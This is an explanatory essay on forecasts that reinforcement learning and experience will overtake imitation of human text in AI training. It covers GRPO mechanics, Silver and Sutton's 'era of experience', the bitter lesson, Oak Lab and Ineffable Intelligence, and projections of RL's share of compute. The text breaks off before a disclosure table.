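# Forecasts that reinforcement learning and experience will dominate AI training

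## How models learn from text and from trial and error

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, in one of two broad ways. The first is imitation, in which they show the model existing text and adjust the weights until it reproduces such text well. The second is reinforcement learning (RL), in which they give the model a task, score its attempts, and adjust the weights to make whatever scored well more likely. RL produces a record of the model's own interaction with an environment, and this data is called experience.

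Some researchers forecast that experience will soon overtake imitation in the training of AI systems. Others expect reinforcement learning to stay limited because it learns little per unit of computation, needs environments that are hard to build and depends on trial runs that use a lot of resources. They disagree partly about how each kind of training works and partly about what "overtake" or "dominate" would mean, since one kind could use the most compute while another uses the most data or contributes the most capability.

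### From raw text to a working model

Training normally begins with pretraining. Developers gather trillions of tokens of web pages, code, scientific papers and other writing, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. At every position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then looks up the token that really came next and computes a loss:

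loss = −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right token at each step, and every token yields a correction. The model picks up facts and skills as a by-product, because it predicts the next line of code better if its weights encode something about what the code is for.

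Few developers publish their whole training process. The Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence does. Its report *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models, the largest of which has 375 billion weights. That model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, the stage that took most of the compute. It was then trained with the same prediction objective on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, with much longer documents. Developers call this second stage mid-training.

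Pretraining produces a base model. It contains a great deal of knowledge but only continues text, so a bug report might prompt it to write a second bug report. Post-training, which includes all later training, turns it into a model that follows instructions. One part of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses the same calculations as pretraining but trains the model to predict the tokens of demonstrations, such as a bug report followed by the steps of a competent repair. The model learns by imitating these demonstrations, which people or another model may write.

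RL trains a model without demonstrations. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, define its terms in line with common usage. An environment is the set of actions the model can take and whatever determines their effects, such as a file system or a copy of a website. A task is a prompt plus a grader, which scores the attempt. The grader may be a person, another model using a rubric, or an ordinary program. When the score comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer, researchers call the method RL with verifiable rewards.

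SFT and RL update a model in similar ways. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes both with one formula, in which a coefficient sets how much each update raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in some text. In SFT, the text comes from a fixed dataset and the coefficient is always 1. In RL, the model has just written the text itself, and the coefficient depends on the text's score. That coefficient can be negative, so RL can make something the model tends to do less likely, while SFT only makes the example text more likely.

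*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard pipeline as pretraining, then SFT, then RL. Developers depart from this order freely. The K2-Horizon team applied RL to its largest model before SFT. It trained separate copies on five kinds of work, merged them, and then used SFT to repair the remaining gaps. DeepSeek skipped SFT for R1-Zero, found that the model's reasoning was hard to read and prone to mixing languages, and then built the better-known R1 by alternating SFT and RL. No one currently starts training a language model with RL because, as Shen and colleagues explain, the number of possible outputs is enormous and a network with random weights almost never earns a reward. It would produce gibberish, leaving almost nothing to reinforce.

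### One coding task through one RL step

Suppose a software library has a function for reading dates that crashes on 29 February. To turn this bug into a training task, a developer needs the three things listed in the KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026): a precise description, a runnable copy of the repository, and a set of tests. Some of the tests fail before the fix and should pass after it. Others already pass and should still pass afterward, which catches fixes that break something else. A fix counts as correct only if it passes every test.

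The model now attempts the task eight times from the same starting point. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. In one attempt, it finds the faulty leap-year check and rewrites it. In another, it wraps the crash in an error handler that returns an empty date, and in a third it edits the wrong file. Each complete attempt, including its reasoning, commands and edits, is called a rollout. The grader runs the tests on all eight patches. Two pass and get a reward of 1; six fail and get 0.

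Those rewards mean little until one knows what to expect of this model on this task. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the first, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the average of the group serves as the yardstick. If the group has G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

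Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each passing rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failing one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the two passing rollouts and lowers the probability of every token in the six failing ones, in proportion to these numbers. Two further terms limit how far one update can move the model and how far it can drift from a reference copy.

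The table gives the same calculation for other outcomes in a group of eight.

| Rollouts that pass | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none to score |

The rarer result gets the larger weight, so one failure alongside seven successes counts heavily. All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so if a successful attempt included ten minutes of pointless searching, the update reinforces the searching too. Training can separate the useful steps from the pointless ones only over many rollouts, some with the searching and some without.

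In practice, each training step covers many tasks. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). That is more than five million rollouts, each of which could be tens of thousands of tokens long. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop the open Olmo 3 models, describes two separate workloads in this kind of training, a generator that writes the rollouts and a trainer that computes the updates. Pretraining needs only the trainer because its text already exists.

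### When every attempt gets the same score

In the top and bottom rows of the table, the eight patches either all fail or all pass, so every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The weights then do not change, although the eight attempts take as much compute to generate as any others. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than earlier methods, because a rollout's advantage depends entirely on comparison with the other rollouts for the same prompt.

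Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, made this exact. For pass-or-fail rewards with k passes among G rollouts, they proved that the GRPO update on one task equals

√(k(G − k))/G × (average direction of the passes − average direction of the fails)

A "direction" here is the change to the weights that would make a given rollout more probable. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the rewards. It is zero when k is 0 or G and largest when the group splits evenly, so the update scales with how much the rewards vary within the group.

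Uninformative groups are common. If a model solves a task with probability p, the G rollouts in a group all succeed or all fail with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, this happens less than 1% of the time on a task the model solves half the time, but 66% of the time on a task it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates and estimated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. The figure depends on the model and the set of problems, and it changes during training as hard tasks become routine.

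One remedy is to discard unanimous groups and keep sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, added this as the last of several changes to GRPO, and the trained model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 42% to 50%. The discarded rollouts still use compute, and they contain information that GRPO's comparison can't use. As Barber and Denain point out, a model can learn from a single good rollout through SFT, so a developer can train on an all-pass group that way. The KwaiKAT Team makes some all-fail tasks usable by giving the model hints about what to inspect, which raised the pass rate on them from zero to roughly 20%.

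### From games to text and back to trial and error

RL is much older than language models. For decades its successes came in games and simulators, such as backgammon, Atari video games, Go, poker and StarCraft II, where a program can play millions of rounds and the score is clear. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Silver and Sutton, two prominent RL researchers who forecast that experience will take over, concede in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that these methods did not carry over from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended ones. Models that learned from human text could handle an enormous range of tasks, though none at AlphaZero's level, and the field largely switched to them. Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) dates the pretraining stage of the resulting recipe to about 2020, and the addition of SFT and RL from human feedback,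 in which the reward reflects which answers people prefer, to about 2022.

The present wave of RL began on 12 September 2024 with o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. Accuracy rose steadily with the amount of RL and with the time the model spent thinking on each problem. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a method for getting similar results. The RL run described above raised R1-Zero's score on the same exam from 15.6% to 77.9% without any demonstrations of reasoning. Karpathy writes that over 2025 RL with verifiable rewards became a major new stage of training at all the labs.

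### Three things that "dominate" can mean

A forecast that RL or experience will dominate training could mean that RL will take up most of the compute used to train a model, or that experience will make up most of the tokens the model learns from. It could also mean that RL will account for most of the abilities that a new model has and its predecessor or its own base model lacked.

RL can dominate a model's new capability without dominating its compute or training data. Suppose a company pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens of human text and then runs RL on 1 trillion tokens of rollouts. Suppose also that a rollout token takes twice as much compute as a pretraining token, because the model has to write it as well as learn from it. RL then takes 2 parts in 12 of the compute, about 17%, and experience makes up about 9% of the tokens. But if the base model fixes 5 of the 100 bugs on the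 company's test and the finished model fixes 60, most of the finished model's ability to fix those bugs came from RL.

A year later the company repeats the exercise with six times as much RL and a cleaner collection of human text. RL now takes 55% of the compute, but experience is still only 38% of the tokens. The score rises from 60 to 80, and comparison runs show that the cleaner text brought 15 of the 20 extra points. RL therefore dominates the compute, but not the data or the gain in score. To save money on its third model, the company pretrains on 12 trillion tokens of rollouts left over from earlier runs and 8 trillion of human text, then finishes with a brief round of RL. Most of the data is now experience, but nearly all the compute goes to next-token prediction. This last case is plausible, since Barber and Denain report that labs already reuse successful rollouts as training examples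 in mid-training.

Each measure is hard to apply. Compute can mean arithmetic operations, chip time or money, and these give different shares whenever chips sit idle while an environment runs. Measuring data requires a rule for what counts as experience. The K2-Horizon team generated about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining. Such text is not clearly human, and in most cases it does not record an agent acting in an environment. Capability is the hardest to divide between pretraining and RL. Crediting RL with 55 of the first model's 60 repaired bugs is a convention, because without pretraining the model would have repaired none after the same RL run.

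Silver and Sutton use all three senses. They expect experience to become "the dominant medium of improvement", which is about capability, and to dwarf the scale of human data, which is about tokens. The vertical axis of their chart of past and future eras shows the proportion of the field's effort and computation that goes to RL. Karpathy combines the compute and capability senses in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. He says that in 2025 labs used compute they had meant for pretraining on long RL runs, and that most of the year's progress in capability came from those runs. RL could have produced most of that progress even if its share of the compute was still small.

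## The case that experience will overtake human data

Silver and Sutton wrote their forecast in April 2025 as a chapter for a book on designing intelligence. Silver led Google DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Sutton, who taught Silver, co-wrote the standard textbook on RL and shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding the modern field.

Silver and Sutton argue that a model that imitates people can become competent at much of what people do, but needs data people have not produced to go well beyond them in mathematics, coding or science. In their view, most human data good enough to improve a strong model has already been used in training or soon will be. Synthetic data from a fixed procedure helps only until the model outgrows the procedure. The model therefore needs data that improves as it does, which Silver and Sutton think can come only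 from its own interaction with an environment.

### Why human data might not be enough

Silver and Sutton claim that the data that can still improve a strong model is running out, which is a narrower claim than the common one that the internet is running out of data. A million new forum posts about fractions, for example, would do little for a model that already solves olympiad problems. They add that progress from supervised learning alone is "demonstrably slowing", but cite no measurement of this. The omission matters mostly for timing, because if useful human data lasted another ten years, the forecast could be far too early even if the rest of the argument were sound.

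The limit on imitation follows from the pretraining loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each token, mistakes included. A model trained on amateur chess games learns to blunder about as often as amateurs do. But amateurs blunder in different ways, so a program that always played the most likely move would avoid many of their individual mistakes and could beat most of the players it learned from. A model trained on both organic chemistry and tax law also covers more ground than any one person. Imitation is less likely to produce a move that none of the players would have considered. Silver and Sutton say that imitation alone "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important topics, which leaves room for it to do so in some.

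Suppose a program generates artificial data by putting random numbers into templates for algebra exercises. Once the model solves all of them, ten million more teach it nothing. RL on a fixed set of tasks stalls in the same way once every rollout passes, so experience avoids the problem only if the environment keeps providing harder tasks. Self-play does this because the opponent is a copy of the learner and improves at the same rate. Mathematics also has an endless supply of theorems, but a model can exhaust a collection of 5,000 software bugs. Much of today's RL is closer to the bug collection.

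### AlphaZero and AlphaProof

The best evidence for the forecast comes from Silver's own systems. AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned only by playing itself, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, put the improvement at about 1,300 points on the Elo scale, from roughly 3,700 to more than 5,000. They work for Sequoia, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Silver's new company. On the Elo scale, a player who is D points stronger has an expected score per game of

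1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

At an Elo difference of 1,300 points, the weaker player would win about one game in 1,800. Between the two systems, DeepMind removed the human games and also redesigned the neural network, so Huang and Lin give the removal too much credit for the gain. Still, AlphaGo Zero showed that a program can far surpass people at Go without seeing any human games. Silver and Sutton add that AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go, and that people changed how they play as a result.

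AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, so a computer can check every step. According to Silver and Sutton, it started from around 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. Its RL algorithm then generated 100 million more by interacting with the proof checker, or about a thousand for each human one. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that experience can outgrow human data, but much weaker evidence that it can replace human data, because these figures don't show whether AlphaProof could have succeeded without the human proofs it started from.

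Both systems also had environments that were unusually easy to plan in. In Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton explained why planning works so well there. A Go program knows exactly how each move changes the board, and the proof language Lean determines exactly what each step of a proof yields. An agent running a laboratory or advising a patient would have to learn the effects of its actions. Sutton said he could think of no case in which a system had properly learned a model of its world and then planned with it, though he allowed that someone might find a counterexample.

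### What an agent of this kind would do differently

Silver and Sutton expect the new agents to differ from today's language models in four ways. First, they would learn from long streams of experience. A chatbot usually answers a question and carries little or nothing over to the next conversation. A health agent connected to a user's wearable devices could track their sleep, activity and diet for months and adjust its advice as trends appeared. It could also recommend something unpleasant now for a benefit next year. Silver and Sutton count an agent as learning even if it adapts only through what it keeps in its context, with its weights unchanged.

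The agents would also act directly on the world, whereas a chatbot mainly exchanges text with a person. They would do this partly through the screens and menus that people use and partly through code. A scientific agent might operate a telescope or a robotic arm.

The agents' rewards would be grounded, meaning they would come from the consequences of an action. Silver and Sutton contrast this with prejudgement, in which an expert judges a proposed action without seeing its results. An expert who scores cake recipes by reading them will mark down a strange recipe that tastes wonderful, and an agent trained on those scores will never learn to propose it. Someone who eats the cake and reports on it provides a grounded reward, even though the signal still comes from a human. Silver and Sutton list dozens of other possible signals, including exam results, profit, energy use and carbon dioxide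 levels, and foresee no shortage of them. This does not settle whether developers can turn such quantities into reliable rewards.

They also cite the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which Silver, Sutton and two colleagues put forward in 2021. It holds that intelligence and its abilities can emerge from maximising reward, because even a simple goal in a complicated environment takes many skills. An agent rewarded only for a shop's profit, for example, would have to learn something about pricing, bookkeeping and customers. The hypothesis concerns what would happen if an agent maximised a reward very effectively, not how to build such an agent or how long training it would take.

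The last difference is how the agents would reason. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for thought and expect self-taught systems to find more efficient ones. They also worry that a model trained on human reasoning inherits its assumptions. A model trained on the best reasoning of 300 years ago would have thought about physics in Newton's terms, and one trained 5,000 years ago might have explained the same events by spirits. People got past those ideas by running experiments. Silver and Sutton want agents to do the same, and suggest that agents learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of each possible action. Before recommending a gym or a health podcast, the health agent could predict how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep.

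RL on language models already has some of this. In the date-bug example, the model ran commands in a real repository, and the reward came from running tests. But each attempt began from the same snapshot and ended when the grader returned a score. DeepSeek also moved away from non-human thought when it went from R1-Zero to the more readable R1. A lab could use nearly all its compute for this kind of RL without bringing about the era that Silver and Sutton describe.

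Silver and Sutton argue that experience can overtake human data now, after RL spent decades confined to games, because of two recent advances. Prototype agents can operate a computer through the same interface as a person, which gives them a rich world to act in. RL has also begun to work on open-ended reasoning, as in AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1. Together, these advances could combine the breadth of language models with AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself. Silver and Sutton also expect older RL techniques to return, including deliberate exploration and value functions, which estimate future reward before a task is finished.

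This answer is reasonable, but it depends heavily on human data. The agents that can use a computer are language models, and they can do so because they were pretrained on human writing. On this account, human data made the era of experience possible, and it may continue to do so for each new generation of models.

### A reward that the user can adjust

A user who asks an agent for help getting fit does not want it to maximise the number of steps on a pedometer at any cost. Silver and Sutton sketch a way around this. A neural network takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the environment, and outputs one number, the reward. For the request "improve my fitness", that number might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. Learning then happens at two levels. If w stands for the adjustable weights of the reward network, the arrangement is roughly this:

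- Lower level: the agent changes its behaviour to increase the reward R_w, which the network computes from measured signals and the user's requests.
- Upper level: the system changes w so that the agent's behaviour leaves the user more satisfied.

Suppose R_w at first depends mostly on steps. The agent learns that a reminder at 11 p.m. gets the user out for one more walk, so it sends one every night. After two weeks the user complains of being tired. The upper level shifts some of the weight from steps to sleep, and the agent stops sending the late reminders because it now gets more reward for protecting the user's sleep. In those two weeks the wearable device recorded thousands of measurements and the user gave one piece of feedback. The main attraction for Silver and Sutton is that a small amount of human data can direct a large amount of autonomous learning.

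The arrangement differs from ordinary RL from human feedback because the user judges actual results, while a rater of chatbot answers judges in advance what looks good. This loosens the limit that human judgment places on the system but does not remove it, because the overall goal is still the user's satisfaction and users can only report what they notice. They will notice two weeks of tiredness, but probably not slow damage to a knee that starts to hurt ten years later. Silver and Sutton offer the scheme as a sketch, without an experiment. They count the correction of bad rewards as a safety benefit but concede that it guarantees nothing.

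### Does the bitter lesson favour RL?

The forecast draws on an older argument. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge, and by a large margin. The underlying cause is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. A researcher who treats the available computing power as fixed can improve a system only by adding expertise. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computing power becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it outperforms the one built on expertise.

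Sutton's examples come from four fields. In 1997, a program based on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with self-play added to search. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems with hand-built knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that researchers had designed to look for edges and cylinders. Each time, built-in knowledge helped at first but later held back progress, until search and learning at a larger scale led to a breakthrough. Sutton ended by asking for agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered."

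Sutton's argument does not justify rejecting language models, though that last line sounds like a criticism of them because they contain much of what people have discovered. Pretraining is itself a general method. It applies one simple objective to any text, needs almost no hand-built linguistics, and has improved with computation for years. Sutton's own examples include methods of this kind. He praised deep learning in speech recognition for using more computation, "huge training sets" and less human knowledge, and those training sets were recordings of people talking. By the standard of 2019, then, learning from human data was one of the successful methods.

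The lesson supports RL only if text counts as stored human knowledge, so that training on it is another way of building knowledge in. Sutton takes this position in the Sequoia interview, where he calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. In his view, they are a positive example because they could absorb the internet and grow enormously with computation. He expects them to become a negative one because the internet is finite and the world is vastly larger, so reliance on human knowledge will eventually hold them back. He judges a method by whether it scales with computation or with human input.

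I find this a fair reading of the lesson, but it turns a historical generalisation into a prediction about data.

Only measurements of pretraining can show when it will stop improving, so the examples of chess and speech recognition don't settle that question. The test of human input also applies to RL, because people have to write the tasks, build the copy of the website and make the grader hard to fool. If that labour has to grow in step with computation, RL in hand-built environments also depends on people, and the lesson counts against it too.

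### Sutton's break with current methods

Sutton accepts that consequence. In July 2026 he and Khurram Javed, his former doctoral student, left John Carmack's company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* quotes his announcement, in which he calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and says they need fundamentally new ideas. That criticism applies to RL on language models as well as to pretraining, since both use those methods.

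Oak Lab starts from what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. No agent can learn everything in advance, so each has to rely on approximations suited to the part of the world it is in. When the agent moves or the world changes, it needs different approximations, so learning can't end when a developer releases a model.

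Today a model's learning mostly ends when it is released. The interviewers from Sequoia objected that assistants remember their users and adapt within a conversation, and Sutton replied that the assistants' weights never change. He wants the process that formed a model's concepts to continue. This standard is stricter than the one in his paper with Silver, which counted adaptation in context as learning. Javed put the disagreement more mildly, saying that developers can do as much pretraining and post-training as they like, provided that the model keeps learning afterwards. He cited a partial exception to current practice, the code-completion model in the programming tool Cursor. The company updates that model's weights using batches of data from many users, but Javed wants one user to be able to teach one copy of a model something specific without waiting for thousands of others.

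The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning from a new example damages what a network learned before. Sutton proposes two remedies. The first is to give each weight its own step size, which sets how far the weight moves after an error. The system would learn these step sizes so that most weights barely move on any one example. The second is to keep adding new units with random weights and find out through training which ones are useful. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that in Oak Lab's early tests, an algorithm with learned step sizes found a real pattern in data, while the standard training method fit the noise. This result is a long way from a working agent, and Javed thinks developers could not switch an existing language model to these algorithms but would have to train a new one from scratch.

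An agent learning from a single stream of experience also can't use GRPO, the most common form of RL on language models. GRPO compares eight attempts from the same starting point, but the agent never returns to the same point. It has to judge each action another way, such as with a learned estimate of future reward. More broadly, *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies four foundations of conventional RL that conflict with the aims of continual learning.

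Sutton also rejects synthetic data, which many labs rely on, as "a big mistake". Javed objects to it because people must decide which synthetic data is good. To train a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, experts would first have to work out what data to generate, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights would not need those experts. He similarly objects to simulators for self-driving cars, because engineers must build them and then fix them whenever they find a mismatch with real roads. He wants agents to learn their own simulators instead. His objection would also apply to most of the environments in which language models now practise.

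Sutton's case against generative AI is weaker where it ignores environments that can check a model's outputs. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports his argument from June 2026 that generative AI imitates well but cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs. This may be true of a model that only imitates, but a language model working with a proof checker or a test suite gets outside evaluation, much as AlphaProof did.

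This makes the forecast hard to score. If RL came to use 90% of training compute, but in environments built for training and with weights frozen on release, many people would say that Sutton had been right, though he probably would disagree.

### What Ineffable Intelligence plans to do

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 and now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April, the largest seed round ever in Europe, and is committed to reaching superintelligence through RL. Junhyuk Oh, who led the RL work on DeepMind's StarCraft II program, will run RL there.

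The company's investors give the most explicit account of the plan. Silver calls the intended system a superlearner, and Huang and Lin describe it as discovering all knowledge through its own experience, from motor skills to scientific breakthroughs, with "No pre-training. No imitation." *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, a press release from the UK government, another investor, says less strictly that the AI will learn for itself and "not just repeat patterns from human data", which would allow some use of human data. The investors' version would rule that out. It also goes further than the 2025 paper, in which Silver and Sutton proposed building on existing technology and cited AlphaProof, which used 100,000 human proofs, as a model.

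Silver and Sutton also now differ in their approaches. Huang and Lin write that Silver's agent will learn in "a world built to teach it", while Sutton and Javed object to worlds that people build. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in Google's cloud. Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed says that this is impossible with current memory chips but might become possible in five to ten years.

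Ineffable's hardest problem may come at the start, when a network with random weights has almost no chance of earning a reward. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem because even a game of Go between two players moving at random has a winner, so it could learn from its first game. By contrast, random keystrokes do not produce a working program, and random molecules rarely make a useful drug. Silver's team will need a world with tasks easy enough for a system that knows nothing, followed by gradually harder ones that lead to physics. Huang and Lin cite the Go results in support of the plan but report none from Ineffable itself.

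A superlearner would also need to understand people to follow their instructions. Without pretraining on text, it would have to learn human language by interacting with people. Silver and Sutton's definition of experience allows for this. They point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, including experience of people.

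## The case that RL will take most training compute

The large AI companies still pretrain their models on human text. Many people in the industry expect that to continue, but also expect RL to eventually use more compute than pretraining. They are predicting much less than Silver and Sutton do. Their forecast would be correct even if models practised on copies of websites that people built, stopped learning at release, and got most of their knowledge from human writing.

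### A bet on millions of tasks

*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh, explains the labs' reasoning. The labs are betting that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of environments, will learn to solve problems in general. Repairing software, filling in tax forms and booking travel all involve noticing that something has gone wrong and trying another approach. A model that had practised this in enough settings might work on an unfamiliar task for weeks, despite errors and unclear instructions.

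One objection is that models learn very slowly. Dwarkesh puts their sample efficiency during training at about a millionth of a person's. The optimists reply that a lab pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions with users. They also doubt that a model must keep updating its weights after release. A new employee may take six months to become useful, but a model could learn the job in context if its context could hold six months of work. Sutton now rejects learning in context as a substitute for changing the weights.

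*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), an essay by Mechanize, which builds RL environments, compares scaling up RL to an earlier change in language models. Developers used to fine-tune a separate model for each language task. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on a much wider range of text, could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Mechanize expects RL across thousands of environments to produce models that adapt to new tasks in the same way.

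Mechanize estimates that RL would need about 10,000 years' worth of tasks, measured in human working time, to use as much compute as the pretraining of a leading model. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years without a break at five minutes each. R1's RL took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 10²³ FLOP per year of tasks, so 10,000 years of tasks would take about 10²⁷ FLOP at the same rate. The rate could change a great deal, because a lab can make more attempts at each task or set tasks that take longer rollouts. Mechanize has a commercial interest in the estimate, since it sells the environments that such training would need.

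There is some evidence that skills transfer. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model partly in more than 1,800 synthetic environments. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the model narrowed the gap with closed models on tool-use tests that used environments and tools absent from its RL training. But this is transfer from some computer tools to others. Dwarkesh considers it an open question whether the same kind of training could produce a better adviser than Lyndon Johnson on how to win a Senate seat in Texas in 1948.

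RL could take most training compute even if skills learned in one field transfer poorly to others. If practice in accounting did little for a model's legal work, a lab that wanted a good legal model would have to pay for separate legal tasks and RL training on them. Weak transfer would reduce RL spending only if training field by field was no longer worth the cost.

### Why the forecasters expect RL to catch up

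Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) quotes a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic. Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, and that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He said companies were working quickly to increase that spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

Dan Roberts of OpenAI projected in a 2025 talk that RL would eventually dominate training compute, according to BestHub's summary, *Can Scaling Reinforcement Learning Turn AI Models into Real Thinkers*. He pictured RL as a cherry that outgrows the cake underneath. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, had compared RL to the cherry on a cake in 2016 to show how small a part it played. Patel and Kourabi (2025), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, reproduced a slide by Roberts in *Scaling Reinforcement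 Learning* under the caption "Where the labs want to go". In June 2025, they noted that labs still spent little on RL compared with pretraining.

In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (January 2026) argue that events have borne out the case for scaling RL. Their best example is OpenAI, which they say used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. They conclude that 18 months of improvement came from post-training and more RL alone. This probably gives RL too much credit, because they also estimate that OpenAI uses 5 to 10 trillion tokens in mid-training, which has the same next-token objective as pretraining. They also say that Anthropic, xAI and Google gained significantly from larger pretraining runs.

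RL could grow quickly at first because it started from so little. Suppose a company spends 1,000 units of compute on pretraining and 10 on RL. Ten times as much RL raises the total by only 9%, from 1,010 to 1,100. The next tenfold increase brings RL level with pretraining and raises the total by 82%, to 2,000. A third would raise the total to 11,000, 5.5 times the previous total, and few companies could afford that increase within a few months.

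Epoch AI used this reasoning to project when the fast growth would end. OpenAI had trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, which it had released only four months earlier. Total compute for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. If RL kept growing tenfold every few months, it would soon reach the scale of those runs and then could grow only as fast as they did. The time this takes is

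months to catch up = log₁₀(F/R) / (1/m − 0.05)

where F is the compute of the largest training runs, R is the compute of RL, and m is the number of months in which RL grows tenfold. The 0.05 is the monthly growth of the largest runs, also in powers of ten. Epoch AI put the largest runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and R1's RL at about 6 × 10²³, a gap of at least 170 times. With m at 4, RL closes a gap of that size in 11 months. With m at 3 or 5, it takes 8 or 15 months. Counting from R1's release in January 2025, RL would catch up between September 2025 and April 2026, in line with Epoch AI's own conclusion that the two would probably converge by 2026.

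Epoch AI based this projection on the growth rate continuing, but did not predict that it would. It warned that suitable problems might run short and that RL might not generalise well beyond mathematics and coding. It also thought leading developers were unlikely to be able to scale RL by many orders of magnitude.

Catching up is also not the same as taking most of the compute. Once RL and pretraining cost about the same, a company has to choose between them. Suppose each tenfold increase in pretraining adds a points to a model's score, each tenfold increase in RL adds b points, and the gains simply add up. The company then gets the highest score from a fixed budget by giving RL this fraction of it:

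b / (a + b)

If a tenfold increase in compute is worth 10 for pretraining (a) and 15 for RL (b), RL should get 60% of any budget. In this simple model, RL takes most of the compute only if b is larger than a. Real gains don't simply add up, because a stronger base model succeeds more often and so gets more from RL, and b may shrink as RL grows. But the simple model shows that years of rapid growth in RL don't imply that it will end up with most of the compute.

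### What developers have disclosed

Few developers publish their compute by stage. DeepSeek did so in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and gave a rougher figure for V3.2. xAI described its RL run in *Grok 4* (2025). The programming-tool company Cursor compared its training with the pretraining of its base models in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) and *Introducing Composer 2.5*. OpenAI gave only the ratio of o3's training compute to o1's. The figures for R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Qwen models are outside estimates. The last column gives RL as a share of RL and pretraining combined.

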